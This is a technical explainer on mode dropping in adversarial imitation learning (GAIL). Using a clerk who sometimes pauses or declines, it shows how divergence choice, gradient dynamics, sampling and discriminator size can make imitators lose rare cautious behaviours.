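# Mode dropping in adversarial imitation and the loss of rare cautious behaviors

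## What is adversarial imitation, and what does it mean to drop a mode?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system (the imitator) learns a skill from recordings of a person or program that already has it (the demonstrator), without a hand-written score for good and bad performance. Adversarial imitation is a family of these methods that trains two models against each other. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's behavior from the imitator's, while the imitator learns to act so that the discriminator cannot tell them apart. When the demonstrations contain several distinct ways of acting, or modes, the imitator often reproduces some and leaves out the rest, which is called mode dropping. This is especially worrying when the missing mode is a rare protective one, such as stopping to ask.

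A clerk at a counter handles 100 requests, proceeding with 97, pausing to check the details in 2, and declining 1. The current request is the state, and the clerk's response is the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to end, which here is a day at the counter.

### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to copy the clerk is behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on the recorded state-action pairs. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, write its training loss as −E[log π(a|s)], which is high when the policy π gives low probability to the action a that the demonstrator took in state s. If all requests look alike to the imitator and its policy can assign any probabilities to the three actions, the loss is smallest at exactly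 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. In this toy case, cloning therefore keeps the rare actions at the clerk's rate.

Outside toy cases, cloning suffers from compounding error, which Ho and Ermon discussed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). A small mistake takes the imitator into a state the demonstrator never visited. The recordings contain no guidance for that state, so the imitator makes more mistakes. Cloning therefore tends to need a lot of data.

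### How GAIL works

Ho and Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the imitator practices in the environment or a simulator, and training compares the state-action pairs it encounters with the demonstrator's. A policy's occupancy measure, written ρ, is the distribution of state-action pairs it encounters, with later steps counting for less.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) breaks the procedure into steps that repeat until training converges. The current policy generates new rollouts. The discriminator D then trains on state-action pairs from both the rollouts and the expert demonstrations. Each pair in the rollouts receives a reward computed from D's output, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward actions with higher rewards.

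Papers disagree about which end of the discriminator's scale stands for whom. Let D(s, a) near 1 mean "demonstrator" and D(s, a) near 0 mean "imitator" throughout. (Ho and Ermon label the ends the other way round, so D and 1 − D trade places in their formula.) The GAIL objective is then:

min over π, max over D: E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] + E_E[log D(s, a)] − λH(π)

E_π is an average over the imitator's pairs, and E_E is an average over the demonstrator's. Discriminator training raises the expression by getting D to label both sources correctly, and policy training lowers it. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ sets its weight. The entropy term is the only part of the formula that rewards variety in itself, but Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their nine test tasks.

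The reward for a single pair is

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

which is close to zero when D is confident that the pair came from the imitator and grows without limit as D approaches 1. For the best possible discriminator, D equals ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), and the reward becomes log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π). It depends only on how much more often the demonstrator produces the pair than the imitator does.

Suppose an imitation clerk declines 1 request in 500 instead of 1 in 100, pauses in 2 percent, as it should, and proceeds with the remaining 97.8 percent. For declining, the ratio is 5, D is about 0.83 and the reward is about 1.79. For proceeding, the ratio is just under 1 and the reward is about 0.69. The neglected action therefore earns a higher reward, as it should. Ho and Ermon also proved that with the best discriminator the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between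 the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. With λ at zero, a perfect solution therefore declines 1 request in 100, but real training stops short of that solution, which is why modes go missing.

GAIL's discriminator scores one state-action pair at a time and never receives the whole day at the counter. Some later systems use slightly longer inputs. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) describes motion-imitation methods whose discriminators score snippets of two to eight frames.

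GAIL caught on because it performed well. On most of the harder simulated-body tasks, it reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's performance at nearly every dataset size. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the demonstrator, while cloning never passed 60 percent. Cloning did better on one task, reaching with a simple arm. These results provide little evidence about modes, however, because the demonstrations for each task came from a single trained policy and the measure was the task score.

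### What counts as a mode

Within a single state, a mode is a cluster of actions separate from any other cluster. Datres and colleagues formalize this by assuming that everything the demonstrator might do in state s falls inside a finite number K(s) of sets, with a distance greater than zero between any two. Passing a slow car on the left and passing it on the right belong to different sets, but steering slightly more or less to the left does not create a new one. Several modes can arise because demonstrators have different styles, because the options are equally good, or because the demonstrator reacted to something missing from the recording.

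Whole runs can also differ when single decisions hardly do. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which presents a cloning method that turns random noise into actions, calls this long-horizon multimodality, meaning that the same sub-goals are completed in different orders. Its example is a simulated kitchen where a robot may handle seven objects in any order. Yet Datres and colleagues estimated between 1.14 and 1.23 modes per state in a kitchen dataset of this kind. Presumably most recorded states fall in the middle of a movement, when only one continuation makes sense. Someone who counts modes state by state could wrongly conclude that such data contain almost no variety.

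Third, modes can correspond to different demonstrators. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) treat the recordings as a mixture of several policies because people differ in skill and habit. They add that one person may also choose differently in the same situation. Suppose ten clerks share the counter and split the work equally. Nine never decline a request, and the tenth declines one in ten. Their pooled records show 1 percent of requests declined, the same as for the single clerk above. A policy that declines 1 percent at random exactly matches the pooled frequencies but resembles none of the ten clerks. A discriminator that scores one state-action pair at a time cannot detect the difference unless the state reveals which clerk is working. InfoGAIL addresses this by giving the policy a latent code, an extra random input meant to select which mode it performs.

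### Dropping, blending and wrong rates

Writers use "mode collapse" to mean different things. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use it for a GAIL policy that "averages over diverse strategies" and produces behavior that no demonstrator would show. This is blending, and with the slow car ahead, an even mix of left and right means driving into its bumper. Li, Hutter and Krause use the term for a policy that collapses onto a narrow subset of trajectories that reliably fool the discriminator. This is dropping, and the imitator drives competently but always passes on the left. An imitator may also keep every mode but use some too often and others too seldom.

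For the clerk, the faults could look like this, per 100 requests:

| | Proceeds | Pauses to check | Declines | Does something the clerk never did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dropping | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blending | 97 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong rates | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The blended acts might be approvals with a refusal letter attached. Blending often leads to dropping, as in the table, because the probability assigned to blended acts leaves less for the others.

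Researchers who evaluate image generators make similar distinctions. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) separates mode dropping from mode invention and reweighting. Blending is one way to invent a mode, and reweighting means producing modes at the wrong rates. A single overall score can hide the difference between dropping a mode and inventing one. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) used a target of five image classes. A sample that covered only four of them had a similar score on FID, a standard measure of image quality, to one that contained a sixth class from outside the target.

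Task success, the usual overall score in robotics, reveals blended modes more readily than dropped ones. Datres and colleagues trained several cloning policies to grasp tissue with a surgical robot from demonstrations that showed two distinct ways to do it. A policy that predicts a single best action averaged the two and succeeded in 0 percent of attempts. Another policy collapsed onto one of the two ways and still succeeded in 85 percent of attempts, so its success rate gave little sign that it had dropped the other.

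The same experiment can produce both dropped modes and modes that survive at the wrong rate. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, which a robot can do by pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise. Every training batch contained both directions in equal number, but the policies put an average of 97.6 percent of their rollouts into one direction, which varied between training runs. Eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 rollouts. The remaining two must have used their more common direction about 88 percent of the time, so they kept both modes but at the wrong rates. None of these policies had a discriminator, so the problem can arise without adversarial training. The experiment also started from a 50–50 split, which is far more favorable to the less-used mode than 99 to 1.

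Whether a mode counts as dropped or as copied at the wrong rate depends on a threshold. Datres and colleagues count a mode as represented when the policy gives it a probability above some value τ, which they set to 0.01 in one analysis. To estimate how many modes a dataset contains, they ignored clusters that held less than 2.5 percent of the actions. Those settings are reasonable for their synthetic tasks, where all modes are equally common, but they don't work for the clerk. Declining, at exactly 1 percent, would not count as represented even in the clerk's own policy, and the 2.5 percent cutoff would exclude both declining and pausing. For rare behavior, the threshold has to be well below the demonstrator's own rate, or the test should compare the policy's rate directly with the demonstrator's.

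### Hesitating, deferring and declining

Hesitating means pausing before acting, as when a driver looks twice at a junction that seems clear. Deferring means handing the decision to someone else, as when a pharmacy assistant passes an odd prescription to the pharmacist. Declining means not acting, as when a locksmith won't open a door for a caller who cannot show that they live there. A trigger state is a situation in which the demonstrator tends to do one of these things.

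In some designs, the imitator should keep rare cautious behavior because its safety is meant to come from doing only what a careful human would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) states this principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that queries the demonstrator when it is unsure, and proves an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

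The Push-T block and tissue-grasping robot experiments both concern alternative ways to do a task. Neither compares doing the task with holding back, so applying their results to caution is an inference. In demonstration data, declining and deferring may appear as explicit actions, but a pause can look like idle time, which engineers do not always want to keep. One advantage of predicting several actions at once, according to *Diffusion Policy*, is that it helps compensate for idle portions of the demonstrations.

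How many modes the clerk has in a state also depends on what the imitator can observe. Suppose the clerk declines requests with an odd-looking signature. If the imitator receives only the typed form, all 100 requests look alike, as the calculations above assumed, and the clerk has three modes in one state. If the imitator also receives the signature, requests with odd signatures are separate trigger states, in which declining may be the clerk's only mode. In both cases, declining makes up one in a hundred of the pairs the discriminator receives from the clerk.

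## Why does adversarial training lose modes?

Without its entropy term, GAIL's ideal objective is lowest only when the imitator matches the demonstrator exactly, so dropping a mode leaves the objective above its minimum. If the imitator still drops modes, either its policy cannot represent everything the demonstrator does, or training never reaches the minimum.

### Three ways to measure a mismatch

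Suppose a racing driver steers around an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show what happens when the imitator's policy can have only one peak. Many policies for continuous actions have this limit because they output a Gaussian, a bell curve centered on one action. Such an imitator can pick a side, or it can spread its steering over both sides and the gap between them and sometimes hit the obstacle. Which option has the lower loss depends on how the loss measures the mismatch between the imitator and the driver.

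Let P be the demonstrator's distribution over actions and Q the imitator's. The forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages over what the demonstrator does:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

If the imitator almost never does something that the demonstrator does, Q(x) is close to zero, and the penalty grows without limit as Q(x) approaches zero. Actions that only the imitator takes add nothing to the penalty directly. Ke and colleagues show that behavior cloning minimizes this divergence.

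The reverse KL divergence averages over what the imitator does:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/P(x)]

Now a missing mode adds nothing directly, while an action that the demonstrator never takes makes the penalty infinite.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It charges for missing modes and for invented behavior, but neither charge can be infinite, because M always contains half of each distribution. The JS divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. (Ho and Ermon leave out the two halves in their definition, which doubles every value without changing which policy is best.)

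Ke and colleagues reduced the obstacle to a choice among three actions. The expert picks a and b equally often and never picks c, which stands for the crash. The imitator has to choose one of three policies: always a, always b, or a blend that picks a and b 28 percent of the time each and c the remaining 44 percent. With natural logarithms, the penalties work out as follows:

| | Always a (dropping) | Blend | Lower penalty |
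|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.58 | Blend |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite | Dropping |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.216 | 0.184 | Blend, narrowly |

When the researchers computed the best policy under each divergence, they got the same three answers. They found the same pattern in a small grid world with an undesirable center square, where reverse KL led to one of the expert's routes, while forward KL and JS led to a policy that mixed them.

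### Is the Jensen-Shannon divergence mode-seeking or mode-covering?

Minimizing a mode-seeking divergence tends to reproduce only some of the modes, while minimizing a mode-covering one tends to spread over all of them. Researchers disagree about which kind the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) describes GAIL as "inherently mode-seeking" and attributes this to optimizing the JS divergence. Ke and colleagues, in their introduction, call JS mode-covering and blame this for imitators that steer between modes.

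Researchers also disagree about whether minimizing Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is mode-seeking. *Uni-Instruct* (2025) groups JS with reverse KL as mode-seeking because the JS penalty for a missing region stays finite. But in *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016), Poole, Alemi and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data with two peaks by minimizing JS, and got a wide curve that covered both.

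These results are compatible because the labels describe how a policy compromises when it cannot match the demonstrator. A policy that can put exactly half its probability on each side of the obstacle brings all three divergences to zero. For a more limited policy, the outcome depends on how bad the available compromises are. In the three-action example, JS is lower for the blend if the blend picks c less than half the time, and lower for dropping if it picks c more often than that. Ke and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper that JS may favor either, depending on the task, the demonstrations and where the optimization starts.

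The distance between modes matters for the same reason. Suppose drivers pass a tree equally often on either side, in lanes one meter wide, and the imitator can only spread its path evenly over one unbroken strip. If it keeps to one lane, JS is 0.216 however far apart the lanes are. If it covers both lanes, it also covers the gap, and JS is 0.13 for a one-meter gap and 0.27 for a three-meter gap. Dropping a lane gives the lower JS only when the gap is wider than two meters. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) explains that either choice can give the lower JS because JS is the sum of two KL terms, one penalizing leaving regions out and the other penalizing straying outside them.

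Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy also fits this explanation. They give the policy and discriminator a code that describes which demonstration to imitate. In theory, training then minimizes the average JS divergence over the codes. If each code leaves only one plausible way of acting, the policy has only one peak to match.

But the choice of divergence can't be the whole explanation. GAIL adapts its training method from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which generate images. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that GANs trained to minimize forward KL still tended to produce only a few modes, even though forward KL has an infinite penalty for missing one. The divergence did have an effect in other experiments. *Cumulant GAN* (2020) used data with eight equally common clusters, and changing the divergence could shift a GAN between covering all of them and selecting some. Poole and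 colleagues trained image generators with several objectives and got more varied images from the mode-covering ones, although they judged this by eye.

The results are mixed partly because GANs do not exactly minimize their nominal divergence. Many train the generator to minimize −log D, which gives faster early progress than the loss that corresponds to JS. In the two-peak test, Poole and colleagues found that minimizing −log D was even more mode-seeking than reverse KL and covered only the higher peak. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), corresponds to JS, so this particular problem applies only to implementations that use log D instead.

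Adversarial training also loses modes because the generator is updated on its own samples. In Poole and colleagues' method, the update is an average over those samples, whichever divergence the generator targets. A mode that never appears among them cannot affect the update, even if the theoretical penalty for missing it is infinite.

### When one mode is enough

Ke and colleagues argue that dropping modes is not a fault in itself, because for many tasks an imitator needs only one of the demonstrator's modes, and learning all of them takes longer. If the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a car that always passes on the left is predictable and does something the expert did, while a car that averages the two crashes. They therefore recommend reverse KL, which favors dropping modes over blending them.

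This argument is good when the modes are interchangeable, but much weaker when one of them is there for exceptional cases. The imitation clerk that always proceeds does what the real clerk did 97 percent of the time, but it also approves the requests that the real clerk would have declined. Ke and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where the dominant mode is desirable, and a clerk's dominant mode is desirable only for ordinary requests.

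In the larger experiments, reverse KL scored similarly to GAIL on three simulated robot tasks and higher on three others. These results cannot show whether reverse KL is safer in practice, because the demonstrations came from trained policies with a single mode and both methods needed some of the task's true reward to train reliably.

### Actions the imitator stops trying

The clerk's three actions are discrete, so a policy can give each one any probability without ever choosing an action in between. An imitator can still lose a rare action during training because it learns only from actions it takes.

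Suppose the imitator declines with probability 0.0001, a hundredth of the clerk's rate of 0.01. It pauses in 2 percent of cases, as it should, and otherwise proceeds. An ideal discriminator gives declining a reward of log(1 + 0.01/0.0001), or about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for proceeding, which is a strong incentive to decline more often. But the imitator receives this reward only when it declines a request, and about 90 percent of batches of 1,000 decisions contain no decline (0.9999 to the power of 1,000), so the incentive has no effect in most batches.

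The average update is also small. A policy of this kind computes a number called a logit for each action, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For ordinary gradient training in this one-state example, the expected update to the logit for declining is proportional to:

- Adversarial training: π(decline) × [r(decline) − average reward]
- Behavior cloning: π_E(decline) − π(decline)

Here π is the imitator's probability and π_E the clerk's. The adversarial update is 0.0001 × (4.62 − 0.69), or about 0.0004. The cloning update is 0.01 − 0.0001, or 0.0099, which is 25 times larger. The gap widens as the imitator declines less often:

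| Imitator's rate of declining | Reward for declining | Chance of no decline in 1,000 decisions | Adversarial update | Cloning update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.10 | 0.7% | 0.0020 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1% | 2.40 | 37% | 0.0017 | 0.0090 |
| 0.01% | 4.62 | 90% | 0.0004 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001% | 6.91 | 99% | 0.00006 | 0.0100 |

Each time the imitator's rate of declining falls by a factor of ten, the reward for declining rises by only about 2. The adversarial update scales with that rate times the reward, and the rate shrinks much faster than the reward grows, so the update becomes weaker when the policy most needs correcting. Cloning doesn't have this problem because its examples come from the clerk, and a batch of 1,000 recorded decisions contains about ten declines however rarely the imitator declines.

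These figures assume plain gradients. Ho and Ermon's original version of GAIL used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one step and rescales the gradient to account for how each parameter affects the action probabilities. With exact averages in this one-state example, the rescaling would cancel the multiplier. With real batches, however, it cannot provide the reward for an action that does not appear in the batch. Larger batches help more, since 50,000 decisions would contain about five declines on average.

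Sampling also makes the problem hard to notice. Ke and colleagues compared true divergences with sample-based estimates and found that the estimates were often much too low for the policies that looked best under forward KL and JS. They suggest this happens because an average over the imitator's own samples never includes the places the imitator fails to visit.

A small set of demonstrations can also miss the rare action. Ho and Ermon's demonstration runs contained about 50 state-action pairs each. Four runs of that length from the clerk would have a 13 percent chance of containing no declines, and in that case neither cloning nor GAIL could learn to decline from them.

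### Uninformative rewards and weak entropy

The calculation above assumed an ideal discriminator that sees only the clerk's choices. A real discriminator may use other differences that are easier to detect. Suppose the imitation clerk's records use a slightly different date format. The discriminator can then identify every imitation record by its date, and D is close to zero for all of them. The reward −log(1 − D) is then also close to zero whether the imitator proceeds or declines, so training does not favor declining. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), an overview of the field, discusses this kind of failure as vanishing gradients. In robotics, jerky movements early in training could have the same effect.

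Engineers sometimes also cap the reward, as Wang and colleagues did in their version of GAIL. In the example above, a cap of 2 would cut the reward for declining from 4.6 to 2, and the reward would not rise if declining became even rarer.

The entropy term in GAIL's objective is supposed to keep the policy varied, but it is usually absent or weak. On the one task where Ho and Ermon used it, its weight λ was 0.001. If the imitator declines at a rate of 0.0001, a term with that weight would add about 0.0000009 to the update for declining, less than 1/400 of the discriminator's contribution. A much larger weight would push the imitator toward declining a third of all requests, because entropy is highest when the policy uses all three actions equally.

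### Does maximizing expected reward cause collapse?

GAIL trains its policy by reinforcement learning, which normally maximizes the expected return (the average total reward). In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that this objective itself makes policies abandon modes, even with perfect exploration.

Their proof uses a policy that picks one outcome i with probability p_i and receives a fixed reward r_i. The expected return is the sum of p_i × r_i. Ordinary gradient training changes each outcome's logit at the rate p_i × a_i, where the advantage a_i is r_i minus the average reward. (The adversarial update for the clerk used the same formula.) For any two outcomes i and j, it follows that:

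d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger update. It then becomes more common still, which increases its next update.

Suppose a policy picks outcome A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. A and B earn a reward of 1 and C earns nothing. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.1. A's logit grows at 0.06 and B's at 0.03, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though both earn the same reward.

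The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong. If every outcome earns exactly the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change. In the example, A pulls ahead only because C is worse than average, and the drift slows as C disappears. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps. The original version of GAIL used rescaled steps, which cancel the probability multipliers. If the averages are exact, two equally rewarded outcomes then keep the same ratio of probabilities, though random variation between batches can still change it.

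Experiments have shown this collapse. In one, Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against others in the same group. The policy reached both endpoints early in training, but by the end nearly all its attempts went to the one with 35 paths. An entropy bonus did not prevent this.

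A remedy called inverse probability scaling divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Rare outcomes then receive proportionally more reward, which cancels the probability that multiplies each reward in the policy update. Each logit now changes at the rate r_i − p_i × R, where R is the sum of the rewards for all outcomes. Training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With this scaling, the policy in the grid experiment kept visiting both endpoints at similar rates, although it still used only a few of the paths to each.

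The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model on puzzles with many valid answers and measured what fraction of the answers it could produce:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In a test on drug design, scaling raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 418 to 1,580 under one reward threshold.

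None of these experiments involved a discriminator. A fixed reward stays the same however rare an outcome becomes, while GAIL's discriminator keeps learning and raises the reward for outcomes the imitator produces too rarely. Its ideal reward, log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), has the imitator's frequency in the denominator, so it partly applies inverse probability scaling. The logarithm makes this correction too weak to cancel the multiplier, as the updates for declining in the clerk example show. Full scaling would cancel it. If the fixed rewards were the clerk's frequencies of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the scaled update for declining would be 0.01 − 0.0001, the same as for behavior cloning.

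The proof therefore applies most directly to GAIL's policy between discriminator updates, when the reward is fixed. If the discriminator learns slowly or stops improving, the policy has more time to drift toward the modes it already produces most often.

Inverse probability scaling would probably do little for an action as rare as the imitation clerk's declines. Sinha and colleagues estimate each outcome's probability from a group of 4 to 64 attempts. At a decline rate of 0.0001, even a group of 64 would contain no declines 99.4 percent of the time. When a decline did occur, the method could also limit how much its reward increased, because they set a minimum of between 0.01 and 0.2 for the estimated probability. The method has only been worked out for rewards given at the end of an attempt, whereas GAIL's discriminator gives one at every step.

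## How little does it cost an imitator to drop a rare behavior?

Dropping a rare behavior moves an imitator only a tiny distance from the ideal solution, because the distance depends on how common the behavior was. This matters when a limited policy can't avoid some mismatch, or when engineers stop training because the remaining mismatch looks small.

### The price of a missing 1 percent

The real clerk proceeds with 97 percent of requests, pauses on 2 percent and declines 1 percent. Suppose the imitation clerk never declines, and instead proceeds with 98 percent and pauses on 2 percent. As before, all requests look alike to the imitator.

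Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

½ × (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.01

The other measures use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. For reverse KL, pausing adds nothing because the rates match, and declining adds nothing because the imitator never does it. Only proceeding is left:

0.98 × log(0.98/0.97) = 0.01005

For the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, the midpoint M between the two clerks proceeds with 97.5 percent of requests, pauses on 2 percent and declines 0.5 percent:

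- KL(P‖M) = 0.97 × log(0.97/0.975) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.005) = 0.0019
- KL(Q‖M) = 0.98 × log(0.98/0.975) = 0.0050
- JS = half the sum = 0.0035

Forward KL includes the term 0.01 × log(0.01/0), which is infinite.

By comparison, an imitator that drops one of two equally common modes has a JS divergence of 0.216, about 62 times as much. The table also includes imitators that still decline, but too seldom:

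| Imitator | Total variation | Reverse KL | JS | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines 1 request in 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.0067 | 0.0021 | 0.014 |
| Declines 1 request in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.0032 | 0.036 |
| Never declines | 0.01 | 0.01005 | 0.0035 | infinite |
| Drops one of two equally common modes | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.216 | infinite |

JS divergence can penalize a harmless fault about as much as a serious one. If the imitation clerk declines at the right rate but pauses to check 5 percent of requests instead of 2, the divergence is 0.0034, almost the same as if it never declined. Minimizing JS divergence would therefore barely favor the extra checking over never declining.

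Forward KL forbids the total loss of a behavior, but it charges little for a near-total loss. If the imitator declines a tenth as often as the clerk, the cost is:

0.01 × log(10) − 0.97 × log(0.979/0.97) = 0.023 − 0.009 = 0.014

If the imitator declines a hundredth as often, the forward KL is 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036. Each further tenfold cut adds about 0.023, so an imitator that declined one request in 6 million would have a forward KL of only 0.1. In practice, nobody at the counter would notice the difference between that imitator and one that never declines.

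### What a guarantee has to promise

Many theoretical results limit an imitator's average divergence from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator declines 1 percent of requests. If the total variation distance is at most 0.002, the imitator must decline at least 0.8 percent, because no action's probability can differ by more than that distance. If the limit is 0.01 or higher, the imitator may never decline. A limit on Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence must be below 0.0035 to rule this out. Limits on average divergence therefore protect a behavior only if they are small compared with that behavior's share.

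*Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with data that form three bell curves, one containing 90 percent of the data and two containing 5 percent each. A model that fits only the large curve has a total variation distance of at most 0.1 and a reverse KL of at most 0.16. But it samples from the two small curves' regions about once in a billion attempts, instead of about once in ten.

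A low enough forward KL can rule out severe losses, but because it is an average, it can hide a few very large ratios of P(x) to Q(x). *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of language models, therefore measures the share of behavior for which P(x)/Q(x) is at least N, and proves that this share is at most the forward KL divided by (log N − 1). For N = 100 the divisor is about 3.6, so forward KL has to be below 0.036 for the bound to guarantee that the imitator does not make a 1 percent behavior a hundred times rarer. In the table, such a cut produces almost exactly that forward KL, so the bound is nearly tight here.

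A more direct protection is a floor on the ratio of the imitator's probability to the demonstrator's. Zhong and colleagues' condition is:

Q(x) ≥ ψ × P(x) for every x, with ψ between 0 and 1

With ψ at 1/4, the imitator has to decline at least 1 request in 400. The condition protects every behavior in proportion to how often the clerk does it, but it guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most 1 − ψ, or 0.75. Three quarters of what the imitator does could therefore be things the clerk never did. An imitator that never declines has a total variation distance of only 0.01, but it fails the condition for every value of ψ.

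Such a floor is achievable in principle. Zhong and colleagues train several generators in turn and, after each one, double the weight of any data it produces too rarely. In an illustrative calculation, they show that a suitable mixture of these generators has a floor of 0.1, which for the clerk would mean declining at least 1 in 1,000 requests. This assumes that a generator can come within a total variation distance of 0.1 of any reweighted data. The proof also concerns generative models, not policies acting in an environment.

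The guarantee in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* limits how probable unlikely events can become but sets no minimum on their probability, so it does not prevent the demonstrator's rare behavior from disappearing. The imitator keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

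Suppose two models are plausible, one with the clerk's true rates and one that never declines and proceeds with 98 percent of requests. The lowest probabilities either model gives are 97 percent for proceeding, 2 for pausing and 0 for declining, so the imitator asks the clerk about the remaining 1 percent of requests. The clerk declines 1 percent of those, so the combined system declines only 1 request in 10,000. The first decline would rule out the second model, but it would take 10,000 requests on average. The ceiling can help indirectly if the imitator can recognize a forged request, because the clerk would almost never approve one.

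### When the demonstrations contain no example

The figures above compare the imitator with the clerk's true rates, but training uses a finite set of recordings. If a driver hesitates in 1 percent of runs and engineers record 80 runs, the probability that none of them contains a hesitation is 0.99 to the power of 80, or 0.45. The probability that exactly one does is 0.36. The engineers would need to record 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of capturing at least one hesitation.

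Forward KL's infinite penalty doesn't affect training if the behavior is missing from the recordings, because behavior cloning averages its loss over recorded actions. Chen and colleagues analyze a model with two possible outcomes, one of them rare. If the data contain only the common outcome, the best-fitting model gives the rare one a probability of zero, and its true forward KL is infinite. Their own measure stays low because the model fails on only a small share of behavior. This suits their purpose of predicting whether a language model will find a good answer in repeated attempts. It is less suitable when the rare outcome is the protective one, because the small share of behavior on which the model fails is then the important part.

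GAIL has no advantage when the recordings contain no hesitations. If the imitator hesitates by chance, an ideal discriminator trained on those recordings gives the hesitation a reward of log(1 + 0) = 0, the lowest possible. Adversarial training then discourages a behavior that the real driver sometimes shows.

### When the discriminator is too small

A real discriminator is also less capable than the ideal one. Ho and Ermon used a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator of limited size can fail to distinguish varied data from the output of a generator that produces only a limited set of items.

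They measure mismatch by what they call neural net distance. In its simplest form, this is the largest difference in average score, between real and generated data, that any discriminator of a given size can achieve. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from the real data, and imagine a generator that only ever reproduces the items in that sample.
2. For any one discriminator, the average score over a large enough sample is close to the average over all the data, much as an opinion poll comes close to the whole population's view.
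3. A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators. A sample of roughly p/ε² items, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, is therefore large enough to bring the two averages within ε of each other for all of them at once.

No discriminator of that size can then separate the generator from the real data by more than ε, even if the real data contain far more variety. Training the discriminator on more real data does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

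Removing the size limit creates a different problem, because an unlimited discriminator can memorize the sample and would then reject even a perfect generator. Arora and colleagues show that the JS divergence between a continuous bell-curve distribution and any finite sample from it is log 2, its maximum. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) explains that the set of possible discriminators has to be small enough for results on a sample to carry over to the full data, but rich enough to detect real differences.

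The theorem is most worrying for behaviors much rarer than 1 percent. A discriminator of Ho and Ermon's design that receives 20 numbers about each state and action has 12,301 parameters. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a sample of about 1.2 million state-action pairs, again ignoring constants. If 1 percent of real pairs are declines, the sample contains about 12,000 of them, so declining is preserved. But a particular kind of decline that makes up 1 in 10 million pairs has an 88 percent chance of being absent. A generator could therefore produce declines at the right overall rate and still lack most of the unusual cases. The analogy with GAIL is imperfect because a GAIL policy chooses only the actions, and the environment supplies new states.

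An imitator can also drop declining altogether, for a simpler reason. If scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing all of the clerk's declines with another action changes any discriminator's average score by at most 0.01. An imitator that never declines therefore stays within a tolerance of 0.01, however large the discriminator is.

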